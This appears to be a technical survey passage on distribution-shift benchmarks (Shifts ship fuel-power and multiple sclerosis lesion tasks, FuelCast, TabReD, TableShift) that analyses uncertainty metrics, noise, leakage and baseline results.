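Suppose a ship can sail into strong headwinds for 480 hours, or take a calmer route that is 3% longer at the same speed. Its engine burns 175 grams of fuel per kilowatt-hour. The model predicts the ship's power consumption correctly on the calmer route, but its prediction is 500 kW too low, about 5%, on the windy one.

| Route | Hours | Predicted power | True power | Predicted fuel | True fuel |
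|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 480 | 10,000 kW | 10,500 kW | 840 t | 882 t |
| Detour | 494 | 9,900 kW | 9,900 kW | 857 t | 857 t |

The operator picks the direct route to save 17 tonnes and burns 25 tonnes more than necessary.

The error adds up because it has the same sign for the whole voyage. If the predictions were instead 500 kW too high or too low at random, independently each minute, the errors would nearly cancel over 28,800 minutes, leaving an average error of about 3 kW, or a quarter of a tonne of fuel. The RMSE on the windy route is 500 kW in both cases, so an operator needs to know how much of a model's RMSE is bias and how much is noise.

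### The sensor log and its partition

The ship is 292 metres long and has an engine with a maximum output of 16,860 kW. The log has one record per minute over more than four years, without the periods when the ship was stationary. A model receives 11 inputs:

- the draught at bow and stern, from the crew's daily reports;
- speed through the water, and acceleration;
- apparent wind speed and its two components, along and across the ship's course;
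- the two components of the current;
- wave height;
- the time since the ship last left dry dock with a clean hull.

*Towards Better Generalization via Distributional Input Projection Network* lists 554,642 records for the real version and 546,543 for the synthetic one. These counts probably exclude the evaluation part, which was not available for that study.

The canonical partition divides the records by wind and time.

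| Part | True wind speed | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Below 19 knots | First 39.4 months after cleaning |
| Development and evaluation, in-domain | Same as training | Same as training |
| Development, shifted | 19 to 26 knots | 6.6 later months |
| Evaluation, shifted | 19 to 40 knots | Most recent 18 months |

Wind speed is a proxy for the parts of the sea state that no sensor measures, and time since dry dock is a proxy for fouling, the growth of marine organisms on the hull. Nobody cleaned the hull during these years, so time since dry dock only increases, and it is higher in every shifted record than in any training record. A model therefore has to extrapolate the effect of fouling.

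The Shifts competition page, *Track 2*, lists other sources of shift in the real log. Sensors drift out of calibration, and water temperature and salinity, which are not among the inputs, vary with region and season. Drift in the power meter would be conditional shift, which the uncertainty scores cannot reveal.

The in-domain test records come from the same months and wind conditions as the training records, so in-domain errors on the real log may well be too low, as they were with the random split of the icebreaker data.

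### Building the synthetic copy

The synthetic version keeps the recorded inputs and the partition but replaces the measured power. As Tsompopoulou and colleagues describe it, the physics model works as follows:

1. From the hull's shape, speed, draught and trim, calculate its resistance in calm water with a standard set of empirical formulas.
2. Add the resistance from wind and waves.
3. Add the effects of fouling, which grow with the time since dry dock. Fouling increases the hull's drag, raises the torque the propeller needs, and changes the flow between hull and propeller.
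4. Find the propeller speed at which thrust balances resistance, and from it the shaft power.
5. Add random noise.

The noise has two independent parts. For a true power of $y$ kilowatts and a true wind of $w$ knots, the recorded value is

$$y' = y + \varepsilon_{\text{power}} + \varepsilon_{\text{wind}},$$

where the two noise terms have standard deviations of $0.025\,y$ and $25\,w$ kilowatts. The first imitates a torque meter that becomes less accurate at high power. The second reflects the team's experience that records from severe weather are the most uncertain. At 10,000 kW and 10 knots of wind, each term has a standard deviation of 250 kW, and together they have one of about 354 kW.

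The noise added to the synthetic copy is known, so researchers can compare it with a model's estimate of data uncertainty, and compare the model's prediction with the noise-free power. They can't do this with the real log, where the share of an error due to noise is unknown.

The physics model can also calculate the power for conditions the ship rarely or never met. Shifts provides 2.5 million extra records whose inputs are drawn independently and uniformly from fixed ranges. Crews usually slow down in severe weather, so a model trained on the log may learn that strong wind goes with low power. Testing it on more records from the log would not expose this mistake, because they contain the same correlation. In the extra records, high speeds are as common as low ones in severe weather, so the mistake increases the measured error. But these records also give equal weight to conditions that no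 captain would choose, so the average error on them poorly predicts the error in service.

The copy leaves out sensor drift, salinity and anything else missing from the formulas. The same formulas produce the power values in every part, so the shift is close to pure covariate shift. A model could pass this test and still do badly on the real log.

### Baseline results on the synthetic data

Tsompopoulou and colleagues trained an ensemble of ten ordinary networks and an ensemble of ten variational networks, which learn a spread for every weight. Each network has two hidden layers of 50 and 20 units, with only about 1,700 weights, and predicts a mean and a standard deviation. The uncertainty score is the total variance. For the F1 scores, a prediction is acceptable if it is within 500 kW of the true value. The table gives the ordinary ensemble's results. Its fourth row gives R-AUC as a percentage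 of the value for a random ranking.

| | Evaluation, in-domain | Development, shifted | Evaluation, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE (kW) | 574 | 691 | 732 |
| Mean absolute error (kW) | 437 | 547 | 574 |
| R-AUC (kW²) | 111,027 | 206,090 | 218,342 |
| R-AUC, share of random | 67% | 86% | 81% |
| F1-AUC | 0.597 | 0.499 | 0.505 |
| F1 at 95% retention | 0.793 | 0.690 | 0.685 |

The variational ensemble's scores are all within 2% of these. Full variational inference failed altogether on the advertising data, but here it works as well as ordinary training. On the shifted evaluation data, the ordinary ensemble has a slightly lower RMSE (732 against 733 kW) and the variational one has a slightly lower R-AUC (217,173). These differences are too small to show whether the more accurate ensemble has better or worse uncertainty estimates.

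RMSE rises by 28% from in-domain to shifted evaluation data, and R-AUC nearly doubles. Tsompopoulou and colleagues conclude that predictive uncertainty correlates well with the loss of accuracy, so operators could use it to assess a deployed model without knowing the true power. R-AUC is weak evidence for this, because computing it requires the true power and it rises with the errors even if the uncertainty scores stay the same. Comparing the average predictive uncertainty with the actual error on each part of the data would give better evidence.

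### How much of the rise is noise?

The shifted records are noisier by design. At 10,000 kW, raising the wind from 10 to 22 knots increases the standard deviation of the noise from 354 to about 604 kW, and its variance by 240,000 kW². The ensemble's mean squared error rises by about 206,000 kW² between the two evaluation sets. If the errors are measured against the noisy power values, and if those winds are typical of the two sets, the added noise could account for the whole rise. Even a perfect model scored against noisy values would exceed the 500 kW error threshold on about 41% of records at 22 knots. Scoring the predictions against the noise-free power would show whether noise explains the rise.

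The ranking of errors also looks worse under shift, with R-AUC rising from 67% of the random value on in-domain data to 81% or 86% on shifted data. This too may come from the noise. The noise varies a great deal between 0 and 19 knots, so an uncertainty score that follows it can separate quiet records from noisy ones. It varies much less between 19 and 26 knots, so the score has little to rank records by. Suppose wind speeds are evenly spread within each part of the data, the power is always 10,000 kW, and a model's errors come only from noise, whose size its uncertainty scores match exactly. Its R-AUC would be 73% of the random value on in-domain data, 91% on the shifted development data and 79% on the shifted evaluation data. The ensemble's percentages are close to these and in the same order, so they are not evidence that its uncertainty estimates got worse.

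Plots of power against speed give the clearest evidence of a real failure. With no wind, or a 16-knot wind from ahead or astern, the ensemble's curve agrees with the physics model within its predicted uncertainty. In a 33-knot head wind, the ensemble underestimates the power needed at high speeds, and its predicted uncertainty does not account for the gap, even though the plotted band extends three standard deviations either way. Such an error can send a ship down the wrong route, but it barely shows in RMSE or R-AUC because they average over every record. With the same wind from astern, the ensemble's members do disagree noticeably more at low and high speeds.

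A fuel planner also needs the size of the uncertainty to decide how much reserve to carry, but R-AUC uses only the order of the uncertainties. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) proves that the uncertainties of other predictions can affect whether raising one prediction's uncertainty improves R-AUC, although the right reserve for a voyage does not depend on how uncertain the model is about other voyages.

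### The winning entry and a physics hybrid

Shifts provided a competition baseline of ten networks with Monte Carlo dropout, each run ten times per input. The competition received 175 submissions across its two tracks, according to Clean Shipping International's *FREE AI BENCHMARKING TO HELP SHIPPING COMPANIES IN ENVIRONMENTAL COMPLIANCE*. A team from IBM Research in Dublin won the ship track with a 13% improvement over the baseline.

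In an interview published by the organiser DeepSea, *IBM Research Dublin, winner of the Shifts Challenge 2023* (2023), team member Shivani Tomar attributes most of the gain to training a separate ensemble for each band of wind speeds, an idea from the team's work on wind turbines, and part of it to better tuning. She calls the separate ensembles the obvious choice because the organisers had created the shift by dividing the data by wind. The team therefore used knowledge of how the benchmark was built that developers of a deployed model would not have about the next shift. Tomar also criticises the benchmark for testing only one extreme split and recommends using several.

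Ahmad Hammoudeh of the University of Mons combined physics formulas with an ensemble of neural networks that uses Monte Carlo dropout. This lowered RMSE on shifted data by 3.4% and R-AUC by 2.3% compared with the previous best results, and by 17.7% and 6.3% compared with the physics formulas alone. So the networks learned patterns that the formulas lacked, and the formulas slightly improved predictions where the networks had no training data.

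The uncertainty estimates seem to have improved less than the predictions. A 3.4% fall in RMSE is a 6.7% fall in mean squared error, and R-AUC would fall by the same percentage if the uncertainty estimates still ranked the errors equally well. If both of Hammoudeh's figures are for the shifted data, the more accurate model ranks its errors slightly worse than its predecessor. If his R-AUC also covers in-domain data, the figures don't show whether the ranking got worse.

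Later results are hard to compare with these. Bach Cuadra, Gales and colleagues published an archive of the ship data in September 2022, and Clean Shipping International reported after the competition that researchers would get the full dataset. Yet *Towards Better Generalization via Distributional Input Projection Network*, from 2025, describes access to the evaluation data as restricted and uses the shifted development data as its test set. Those records only include winds up to 26 knots, so they are a milder test than the evaluation data.

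### FuelCast: three ships, but no uncertainty scores

*FuelCast* (Viga, Mueck and colleagues, 2025) is a newer benchmark that covers more ships. It provides records at five-minute intervals from two cruise ships, over three and twelve months, and an offshore supply ship, over six months. The target is fuel flow, which onboard meters measure directly. The table gives the average results over the three ships; a higher R² is better.

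| Model | Mean absolute error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic formula in speed alone | 0.052 | 0.689 |
| CatBoost | 0.043 | 0.760 |
| Plain neural network | 0.044 | 0.761 |
| TabPFN, 500 training records | 0.041 | 0.757 |
| TabPFN, 1,000 training records | 0.040 | 0.742 |

TabPFN, the pretrained model for tables, has the lowest mean absolute error although it receives at most 1,000 training records. By R², which penalises large errors more, its 1,000-record version ranks behind CatBoost and the plain network. This is due to the supply ship, for which TabPFN's R² is 0.427, below even the speed formula's 0.472, and varies widely between test periods. Viga and colleagues trace the ship's unusual results to a single period in which it operated differently. Adding information from the previous hour lowered TabPFN's average error to 0.038, probably because it shows whether the ship is speeding up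 or slowing down.

FuelCast divides each ship's log into five consecutive periods and tests on each in turn, training on the other four. This avoids the leakage between neighbouring minutes. But when the test period is one of the middle three, the model has trained on both earlier and later records, so it can interpolate the effects of fouling and season, whereas the Shifts models must extrapolate them. FuelCast also tests each model on the ship it was trained on, so it doesn't measure how well the model would do on another ship.

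Viga and colleagues acknowledge that they used only standard regression scores and did not examine model uncertainty in depth. TabPFN predicts a probability distribution, so researchers could score its uncertainty on the same data without new training. Long field records remain rare in this kind of work. For example, only one of the seven engineering datasets that Lawal and colleagues use consists of real field measurements taken over time, which are air-quality readings from beside an Italian road.

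## Finding multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans from new hospitals

The other task in Shifts 2.0, finding multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans, has 33 training scans, compared with more than half a million training records in the ship log. Multiple sclerosis is an incurable disease of the central nervous system that affects about 2.8 million people. It leaves lesions in the brain's white matter, and doctors track their number and volume with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Outlining lesions by hand is slow, and experts often disagree about where a lesion ends.

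A model for this task labels each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel, here a one-millimetre cube) in a scan as lesion or not. One scan therefore provides millions of labels, but 33 scans are a small sample of patients and scanners. Malinin and colleagues say that with so little data, a model almost always works under some shift, even on scans that count as in-domain.

### Six sites, and how much a new one matters

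| Place | Scanner | Field strength | Original voxel size (mm) | Annotators | Training / development / evaluation scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rennes | Siemens Verio | 3 T | 0.50 × 0.50 × 1.10 | 7 | 8 / 2 / 5 |
| Bordeaux | GE Discovery | 3 T | 0.47 × 0.47 × 0.90 | 7 | 5 / 1 / 2 |
| Lyon | Siemens Aera, Philips Ingenia | 1.5 T, 3 T | 1.03 × 1.03 × 1.25, 0.74 × 0.74 × 0.70 | 7 | 10 / 2 / 17 |
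| Best (Netherlands) | Philips Medical | 3 T | 0.82 × 0.82 × 2.20 | 2 | 10 / 2 / 9 |
| Ljubljana | Siemens Magnetom Trio | 3 T | 0.47 × 0.47 × 0.80 | 3 | 0 / 25 / 0 |
| Lausanne | Siemens Magnetom Trio | 3 T | 1.00 × 1.00 × 1.20 | 2 | 0 / 0 / 74 |

The first four sites are in-domain, and the last two supply the shifted data. The patients also differ in total lesion volume, which averages 10.0 ml in the in-domain evaluation scans, 17.1 ml in Ljubljana and 3.3 ml in Lausanne.

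To choose the partition, Malinin and colleagues left out one site at a time, trained an ensemble of five networks on the other sites and tested it on the one left out. The scores are percentages, and higher is better. They use normalised Dice, a measure of overlap explained below.

| Site left out | In-domain test scans | Site left out | Lausanne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rennes | 68.0 | 72.5 | 66.5 |
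| Bordeaux | 66.3 | 72.7 | 63.3 |
| Lyon | 65.2 | 70.7 | 64.5 |
| Best | 66.7 | 58.4 | 61.9 |
| Ljubljana | 68.9 | 50.9 | 57.5 |

The ensembles did better on each French site left out of training than on the sites they were trained on. The French scans all come from one earlier dataset, so the training set still contains closely related scans when one site is left out. Malinin and colleagues chose Ljubljana as the shifted development site because it caused the largest drop in performance, so the benchmark measures a larger loss than is typical at a new hospital.

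Ljubljana's scans also seem to be harder for any model. An ensemble trained on Ljubljana alone scored 57.0 there but between 63.5 and 70.3 on the four in-domain sites. As with the weather data, part of the gap between in-domain and shifted scores would remain even if the training data matched the test data. Lausanne's score, by contrast, varied with the training data. It was 57.5 without Ljubljana in the training set and at least 61.9 with it. This may be because the two sites use the same scanner model, although the training sets that included Ljubljana were probably also larger.

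Scarce data make even simple settings unreliable. A network outputs a lesion probability for each voxel, and a threshold turns it into a yes or no. For models trained on one site, Malinin and colleagues set the threshold on that site's development scans, but each in-domain site had only one or two. The chosen values ranged from 0.1 for Bordeaux to 0.8 for Rennes. Setting the threshold on scans from Ljubljana instead, without retraining, raised the score there from 35.8 to 47.4 for the Rennes model and from 42.5 to 52.4 for the Lyon model, but did not improve the Bordeaux model's score.

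### Why Dice favours patients with more lesions

The usual score for an outline is the Dice coefficient, which is F1 computed over voxels. With TP the lesion voxels that the model finds, FN those it misses and FP the healthy voxels it marks by mistake,

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

Dice tends to rise with a patient's lesion load, the share of voxels that are lesion. A patient with few lesions has about as much healthy tissue as one with many, so a model can mislabel about as many healthy voxels as lesion. These errors lower Dice more when there are few true lesion voxels.

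Normalised Dice corrects for this by multiplying the false alarms by a factor $\kappa$ that depends on the patient:

$$\text{nDice} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + \kappa\,FP + FN}, \qquad \kappa = h\left(\frac{1}{r} - 1\right).$$

Here $h$ is the patient's ratio of lesion voxels to other voxels, and $r$ is a reference load. Malinin and colleagues set $r$ to 0.1%, roughly the average load. A patient with $h = r$ has $\kappa = 1$.

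Take two scans of ten million voxels each. In both, the model finds 80% of the lesion voxels and wrongly marks 2,000 healthy ones.

| | Heavy load | Light load |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion voxels | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Found (TP) | 16,000 | 1,600 |
| Missed (FN) | 4,000 | 400 |
| False alarms (FP) | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Dice | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| $\kappa$ | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Normalised Dice | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Normalised Dice depends only on the share of lesion voxels found and the rate of false alarms in healthy tissue, so it is the same for both patients.

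*Tackling Bias in the Dice Similarity Coefficient* (Raina, Molchanova and colleagues, 2023) tested the correction, normalised Dice, on the public Shifts scans. A U-Net ensemble had a Dice score of 0.502 on the half of the patients with lower lesion loads and 0.652 on the other half. With normalised Dice, the scores were 0.584 and 0.619, and the rank correlation between score and lesion load fell from 0.48 to 0.06.

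The correction assumes that false alarms are spread over healthy tissue, but many lie along the edges of real lesions and so increase with lesion volume. In Ljubljana, the correlation with lesion load fell only from 0.57 to 0.46. The correction also gives little weight to false alarms in patients with few lesions (a fifth of the normal weight in the example), although a false lesion may matter a great deal to someone in an early stage of the disease.

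A single U-Net's Dice score is 14.7 points lower on the Lausanne scans than on the in-domain evaluation scans, and its normalised Dice score is 11.8 points lower. So about a fifth of the apparent loss seems to come from the lighter lesion loads in Lausanne.

### The baselines

The main baseline is a 3D U-Net, a network that compresses the image in steps and then expands it, with shortcuts that preserve fine detail. UNETR replaces the compressing half with a transformer. Malinin and colleagues trained five copies of each network for the deep ensembles and also tested U-Nets with Monte Carlo dropout. Each cell gives normalised Dice in percent, then R-AUC (lower is better).

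| Model | In-domain evaluation | Ljubljana | Lausanne |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, single | 67.6 / 2.77 | 49.3 / 7.84 | 55.8 / 9.87 |
| U-Net, ensemble | 68.9 / 1.76 | 50.9 / 4.66 | 57.5 / 7.40 |
| U-Net trained with dropout, single | 63.9 / 2.66 | 48.4 / 8.76 | 54.4 / 9.71 |
| U-Net, Monte Carlo dropout | 61.8 / 2.52 | 44.7 / 6.77 | 50.1 / 7.89 |
| UNETR, single | 69.3 / 1.95 | 51.6 / 6.17 | 56.8 / 6.47 |
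| UNETR, ensemble | 71.4 / 0.63 | 53.5 / 1.52 | 59.5 / 2.88 |

The UNETR ensemble scores 2 to 3 points higher than the U-Net ensemble at every site but is no more robust. Both lose 18 points in Ljubljana and 11 to 12 in Lausanne.

The UNETR and U-Net ensembles differ far more in their uncertainty estimates than in their segmentation accuracy. In Lausanne, the UNETR ensemble's error (100 minus normalised Dice) is only 5% lower than the U-Net ensemble's, but its R-AUC is 61% lower, so almost all of its R-AUC advantage comes from ranking the voxels better. In Ljubljana, Monte Carlo dropout lowered normalised Dice from 48.4 to 44.7 but improved R-AUC from 8.76 to 6.77. Part of that improvement may come from the choice of uncertainty score, since the single networks used entropy and the combined ones used a measure of knowledge uncertainty.

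A random ranking would give an R-AUC of about 20, roughly half the error, and all these values are far below that. Random ranking is easy to beat because most of the brain is obviously free of lesions and the models correctly assign it low uncertainty. Malinin and colleagues also compute each retention curve within one scan and then average over patients, so these R-AUC values cannot show whether a model is more uncertain about a badly outlined scan from Lausanne than about a well outlined one from Rennes.

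Later tools have more training data. *Mechanistic Insights into the Role of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a review of work on multiple sclerosis, describes LST-AI, an ensemble of three 3D U-Nets. It was trained on 491 annotated pairs of scans, about 15 times as many scans as in the Shifts training set. But unfamiliar scanners remain a problem. *Adaptive multi-stage domain unlearning for white-matter lesion segmentation* says that variation between scanners harms the diagnostic quality of MRI more than any other factor, and that getting expert outlines for each new scanner is often impractical.

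### Counting lesions is harder than outlining them

Doctors need to know both the outline of each lesion and the number of lesions. *Novel structural-scale uncertainty measures and error retention curves* (Molchanova, Raina and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes errors on single voxels, which distort a lesion's outline, from errors on whole lesions, which make the count wrong.

Malinin and colleagues measure lesion detection with an F1 score, counting a predicted lesion as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with a real one is above 0.5. IoU is the volume the two share divided by the total volume they cover. The U-Net ensemble's F1 is 27.7% on in-domain evaluation scans, 16.7% in Lausanne and 9.0% in Ljubljana. UNETR's is 35.6%, 18.9% and 15.8%, so its lead shrinks from 8 points on in-domain scans to 2 in Lausanne. Normalised Dice doesn't show how low these scores are or how much of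 UNETR's lead disappears in Lausanne.

Some lesions count as missed because they are small. If a lesion is a cube 3 voxels wide and the prediction extends one voxel too far on every side, the IoU is 27/125, or 0.22, and the lesion counts as missed. With the same error, a cube 10 voxels wide has an IoU of 0.58 and counts as found. Lesion F1 therefore has its own bias against small lesions, and the shifted sites have more patients with small lesions.

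### Uncertainty for a voxel, a lesion and a patient

A doctor cannot review a million voxels one at a time, so *Structural-Based Uncertainty in Deep Learning Across Anatomical Scales* (Molchanova, Raina and colleagues, 2023) computes uncertainty at three scales and tests each measure against the corresponding type of error.

The voxel-level uncertainty scores are the usual ones for classification, such as entropy and mutual information. They tend to be highest along the borders of lesions, so they mostly identify errors in how the lesions are outlined.

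**Lesion.** Let $L$ be a lesion that the ensemble predicts, and $L^m$ the lesion predicted by member $m$ that overlaps it most. The lesion's uncertainty is the members' average disagreement about its shape:

$$\text{LSU} = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\text{IoU}(L, L^m).$$

If all five members of an ensemble mark a lesion, each with an IoU of 0.7, its uncertainty is 0.3. If only two of the five mark another lesion, each with an IoU of 0.9, its uncertainty is 0.64, and it is more likely to be a false alarm. Averaging voxel uncertainties might not distinguish the two lesions, because a small lesion consists largely of border voxels, which are uncertain even when all members agree that the lesion is there.

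**Patient.** Applying the same formula to all the voxels that the ensemble marks in a scan gives one number per patient, which should identify scans whose segmentation is poor overall. Averaging voxel uncertainty over the brain instead would probably make the number depend too much on how many lesions there are, since more lesions mean more uncertain borders.

Molchanova and colleagues tested these measures on 404 scans: the in-domain and shifted evaluation scans, the Ljubljana scans, 162 from Basel, and 110 showing white-matter damage from a vascular disease. The disagreement measures were better than averages of voxel uncertainty at detecting false lesions and poorly segmented scans.

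None of this gives a missed lesion its own uncertainty score, because the ensemble predicted no lesion there. Malinin and colleagues observed that voxels in missed lesions can be more uncertain than the background, so a voxel map may still reveal some of them. If a few ensemble members did mark the lesion, their disagreement with the others also raises the patient's score. If every member misses the lesion with high confidence, it won't show up in the voxel, lesion or patient scores.

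Lesion uncertainty also reflects more than the risk of error. *Interpretability of Uncertainty* (2024), a study of lesions in the brain's cortex, found that prediction quality explained much of the variation in uncertainty. But uncertainty also tended to be higher for elongated, irregular lesions and lower for lesions containing bright voxels. All the features together explained at most 66% of the variation.

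### Does error detection outlast accuracy?

A recent experiment on another kind of medical image suggests that uncertainty can remain informative even when a model no longer outlines structures accurately. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) trained a U-Net to trace blood vessels in photographs of the retina, then added noise and blur to the test images. The second column below shows the ROC-AUC for using uncertainty to detect wrong pixels, where 0.5 is chance. The last column shows how much the error rate falls among the remaining pixels after a person takes over the most uncertain pixels in each image.

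| Artificial shift | Dice | Error detection | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.764 | 0.765 | 45.6% |
| Mild | 0.517 | 0.648 | 7.9% |
| Strong | 0.186 | 0.655 | 25.0% |

Maganti compares a 75% fall in Dice with a 14% fall in error detection. This makes the uncertainty scores look more robust than they are, because the error detection scale starts at 0.5, not zero. Measured from 0.5, error detection fell by about 40%. Mild shift reduced error detection as much as strong shift did, and made handing pixels to a person nearly useless.

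Real shift had a smaller effect. On two other retinal datasets, Dice fell from 0.791 to about 0.73, and error detection fell from 0.850 to 0.846 on one and 0.835 on the other. The study has only 20 test images from the original dataset. Without any shift, error detection on those images was 0.765 in one experiment and 0.850 in another, a difference nearly as large as the drop under strong shift.

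Maganti recommends checking error detection on a few labelled images at each new site and, if it falls below about 0.70, flagging whole images instead of pixels. This resembles moving from voxel-level to patient-level uncertainty. Maganti also warns of thin retinal vessels that the network confidently labels as background, which are comparable to the overlooked lesions.

### A test set that never leaves the hospital

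Researchers cannot download the Lausanne scans, because patients may withdraw their data at any time and the hospital can only honour a withdrawal if it controls every copy. Researchers instead submit a container, a package with their model and all the software it needs, and the organisers run it on the hidden scans and return the scores. In the competition, each team could submit three times for scoring on the evaluation data, which limited how far it could tune a model to that data.

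This arrangement also keeps the scans out of other models' training data, a protection that the published translation test lacks. But it makes the benchmark depend on somebody continuing to run it. Malinin and colleagues promised a permanent leaderboard on Grand-Challenge, a platform for medical-imaging competitions, and in 2023 Raina and colleagues still described the hidden scans as in use for official benchmarking. Anyone planning to use them would need to confirm that the leaderboard still accepts submissions. The organisers have promised to publish the ship evaluation data if the leaderboard closes, but they cannot publish the Lausanne scans. Outside researchers would then have only the 25 scans from Ljubljana as shifted test data, and they are supposed to use those scans to develop their models.

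## Business data tables tested on later dates

A model that predicts restaurant cooking times for a food-delivery app is trained on past orders but used on later ones. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) collects eight business datasets with recorded dates, so that models can be trained on earlier records and tested on later ones. The paper examines whether the methods that lead academic benchmarks for tabular data still lead under these conditions.

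### What earlier tables lacked

Rubachev and colleagues reviewed 100 datasets from earlier tabular benchmarks. Among those without other faults, 53 could have drifted over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed for a split by date. Eleven of the 100 leaked information about the test targets. One of these is used to predict whether Australian electricity prices will rise or fall, and a random split lets some models reach almost 100% accuracy on it. Another of the eleven is the in-domain part of the Shifts weather data, where models can train on records from after the test time.

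Most of the older tables have fewer than 60 features. One on flight delays lists little more than the airline, the time and the two airports. A company would add whatever other data it has. TabReD's grocery-delivery data, for example, include courier availability and past delivery times for different times of day. The median TabReD dataset has 261 features, compared with 10 to 23 in the earlier benchmarks.

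| Dataset | Target | Rows used (full size) | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sberbank Housing | Sale price of a Moscow home | 20,000 | 387 |
| Homesite Insurance | Whether a customer buys a policy | 224,000 | 296 |
| Ecom Offers | Whether a shopper redeems a discount | 106,000 | 119 |
| HomeCredit Default | Whether a borrower defaults | 381,000 (1.5 million) | 696 |
| Cooking Time | Time to prepare a restaurant order | 228,000 (10.6 million) | 195 |
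| Delivery ETA | Time to deliver groceries | 224,000 (6.9 million) | 225 |
| Maps Routing | Car travel time per kilometre | 192,000 (8.8 million) | 1,026 |
| Weather | Temperature | 605,000 (6.0 million) | 98 |

The first four come from contests on the platform Kaggle, and the other four from systems in use at a large technology company. Rubachev and colleagues drew random samples from the largest datasets to make tuning many models practical. For Cooking Time, they kept about one order in 46, which also removed most near neighbours, so a random split probably leaks less than it would in the full log.

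### Random test rows against later ones

For the central experiment, Rubachev and colleagues took three time windows from each dataset. They split each window once by date and once at random, into parts of the same sizes. They trained four models on both splits, with 15 random seeds each: a plain neural network, a network with embeddings (which turn each numerical feature into a learned vector), XGBoost, and TabR. TabR, a retrieval model, looks up similar training rows and uses their targets for its prediction.

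XGBoost's lead over the networks was smaller on later rows than on random ones in six of the eight datasets. With random splits, TabR beat the plain network on Cooking Time and Homesite Insurance, but it was slightly behind in the benchmark's main test, which uses later rows. On Weather, TabR beat XGBoost with random splits but was only level with it in the main test.

Rubachev and colleagues show the random-split scores only in plots, but they give the main test results in a table. Ranks are averaged over all eight datasets, and lower is better for both ranks and RMSE.

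| Method | Average rank | Homesite, AUC | Ecom Offers, AUC | Cooking Time, RMSE | Weather, RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of networks with embeddings | 2.4 | 0.9629 | 0.5981 | 0.4806 | 1.495 |
| XGBoost | 2.9 | 0.9601 | 0.5763 | 0.4823 | 1.467 |
| Network with embeddings | 3.8 | 0.9621 | 0.5957 | 0.4812 | 1.518 |
| Plain network | 5.0 | 0.9500 | 0.6015 | 0.4820 | 1.547 |
| ModernNCA (retrieval) | 5.6 | 0.9514 | 0.5765 | 0.4825 | 1.506 |
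| TabR (retrieval) | 6.0 | 0.9487 | 0.5943 | 0.4828 | 1.467 |
| Linear model | 8.8 | 0.9290 | 0.5665 | 0.4882 | 1.768 |

Both retrieval models rank below the plain network, although they consistently beat it on an older benchmark. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that old rows become less useful as the data drift, and that the many noisy or correlated features make it harder to find rows that are really similar. The random-split comparison supports the first explanation, because the features are the same in both splits and only the dates differ.

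Boosted trees still perform well overall. XGBoost has a better average rank than a single network with embeddings, but ranks vary between datasets by about 1.5 places, so the order of the leading methods is uncertain.

On some of these tasks, the error that remains with every method matters more than the choice of method. On Cooking Time, the best ensemble's RMSE is only 1.6% lower than the linear model's. The target is the logarithm of the minutes, so if the logarithm is natural, an RMSE of 0.48 gives a typical range of about 12 to 32 minutes around a 20-minute prediction. An interval that is narrow for predictable orders and wide for the rest could help a customer more than any change of method in the table, but TabReD's scores do not measure the quality of such intervals.

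### How to choose settings without losing recent data

TabReD uses the last records before the test period as development data, so the model never trains on the records closest in time to the ones it must predict.

Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, kept TabReD's later test rows and changed only how the earlier rows are divided between training and development. Dividing them randomly improved the average score of eleven methods by 2.17%. Part of this gain comes from training on more recent data. In a separate test of three methods with the same development data, training on data right up to the test period improved scores by 1.62% on average and by 2.19% for ModernNCA.

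However, the random division also made results less stable, raising their standard deviation by 154% on average. Cai and Ye therefore propose training on the most recent rows and using the oldest as development data. The training data are then about equally far in time from the development data and the test data, which lie in opposite directions. This gave the same average gain (2.18%) and raised the standard deviation by only 17%.

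They conclude that their approach especially helps retrieval models, but their averages give little support for this. With the random division, the plain network gained 4.3%, ModernNCA 2.5% and TabR 2.0%, which is slightly less than the average method gained. TabR's average rank was about 8 with either division. Recent training rows help most other methods about as much as they help retrieval models.

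Cai and Ye also gave the models the date as an input. Entering it as six plain features (year, month, day and so on) made scores slightly worse. Encoding it as daily, weekly, monthly and yearly cycles improved the plain network's score by 1.3%, but improved ModernNCA's by only 0.3% and barely changed the score of the network with embeddings.

None of this is an argument for random test rows, since Cai and Ye measured all these gains on later ones.

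### TableShift: new groups instead of later dates

Business data can also shift when a company applies a model to new kinds of customers. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) assembles 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from finance, education, public policy, health care and voting, each with 8,280 to 5.9 million records. In every task, the shifted data come from a group absent from the training data. The table shows how much accuracy a tuned baseline (XGBoost or LightGBM, both boosted trees) lost on the shifted data in six of the tasks.

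| Task | Shifted group | Share of "yes", in-domain → shifted | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a pupil answer correctly? | Ten new schools | 69.5% → 43.7% | 34.5 |
| Will a home-equity borrower fall 90 days behind? | Applicants with poorer credit ratings | 25.5% → 56.9% | 22.6 |
| Does a person have public health insurance? | People with disabilities | 22.4% → 63.6% | 14.5 |
| Does a college have a low completion rate? | Other types of institution | 12.7% → 31.1% | 11.2 |
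| Does a child have high blood lead? | Poorer households | 2.9% → 8.0% | 5.1 |
| Does a worker earn at least $56,000? | New England | 32.1% → 39.8% | 1.3 |

These losses are probably larger than a typical new group would cause. Gardner and colleagues accepted only tasks with a statistically significant loss, and when several groups were equally plausible choices to hold out, they chose the one that caused the largest loss. Splitting the records for a sepsis task by hospital caused no loss, so they split them by length of stay instead.

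In-domain and shifted accuracy had a correlation of 0.81 across all tasks and 19 methods. The main exceptions were the first four tasks in the table, which had the largest changes in the share of "yes" answers. In-domain accuracy and the size of this label shift together explained 99% of the variation in shifted accuracy.

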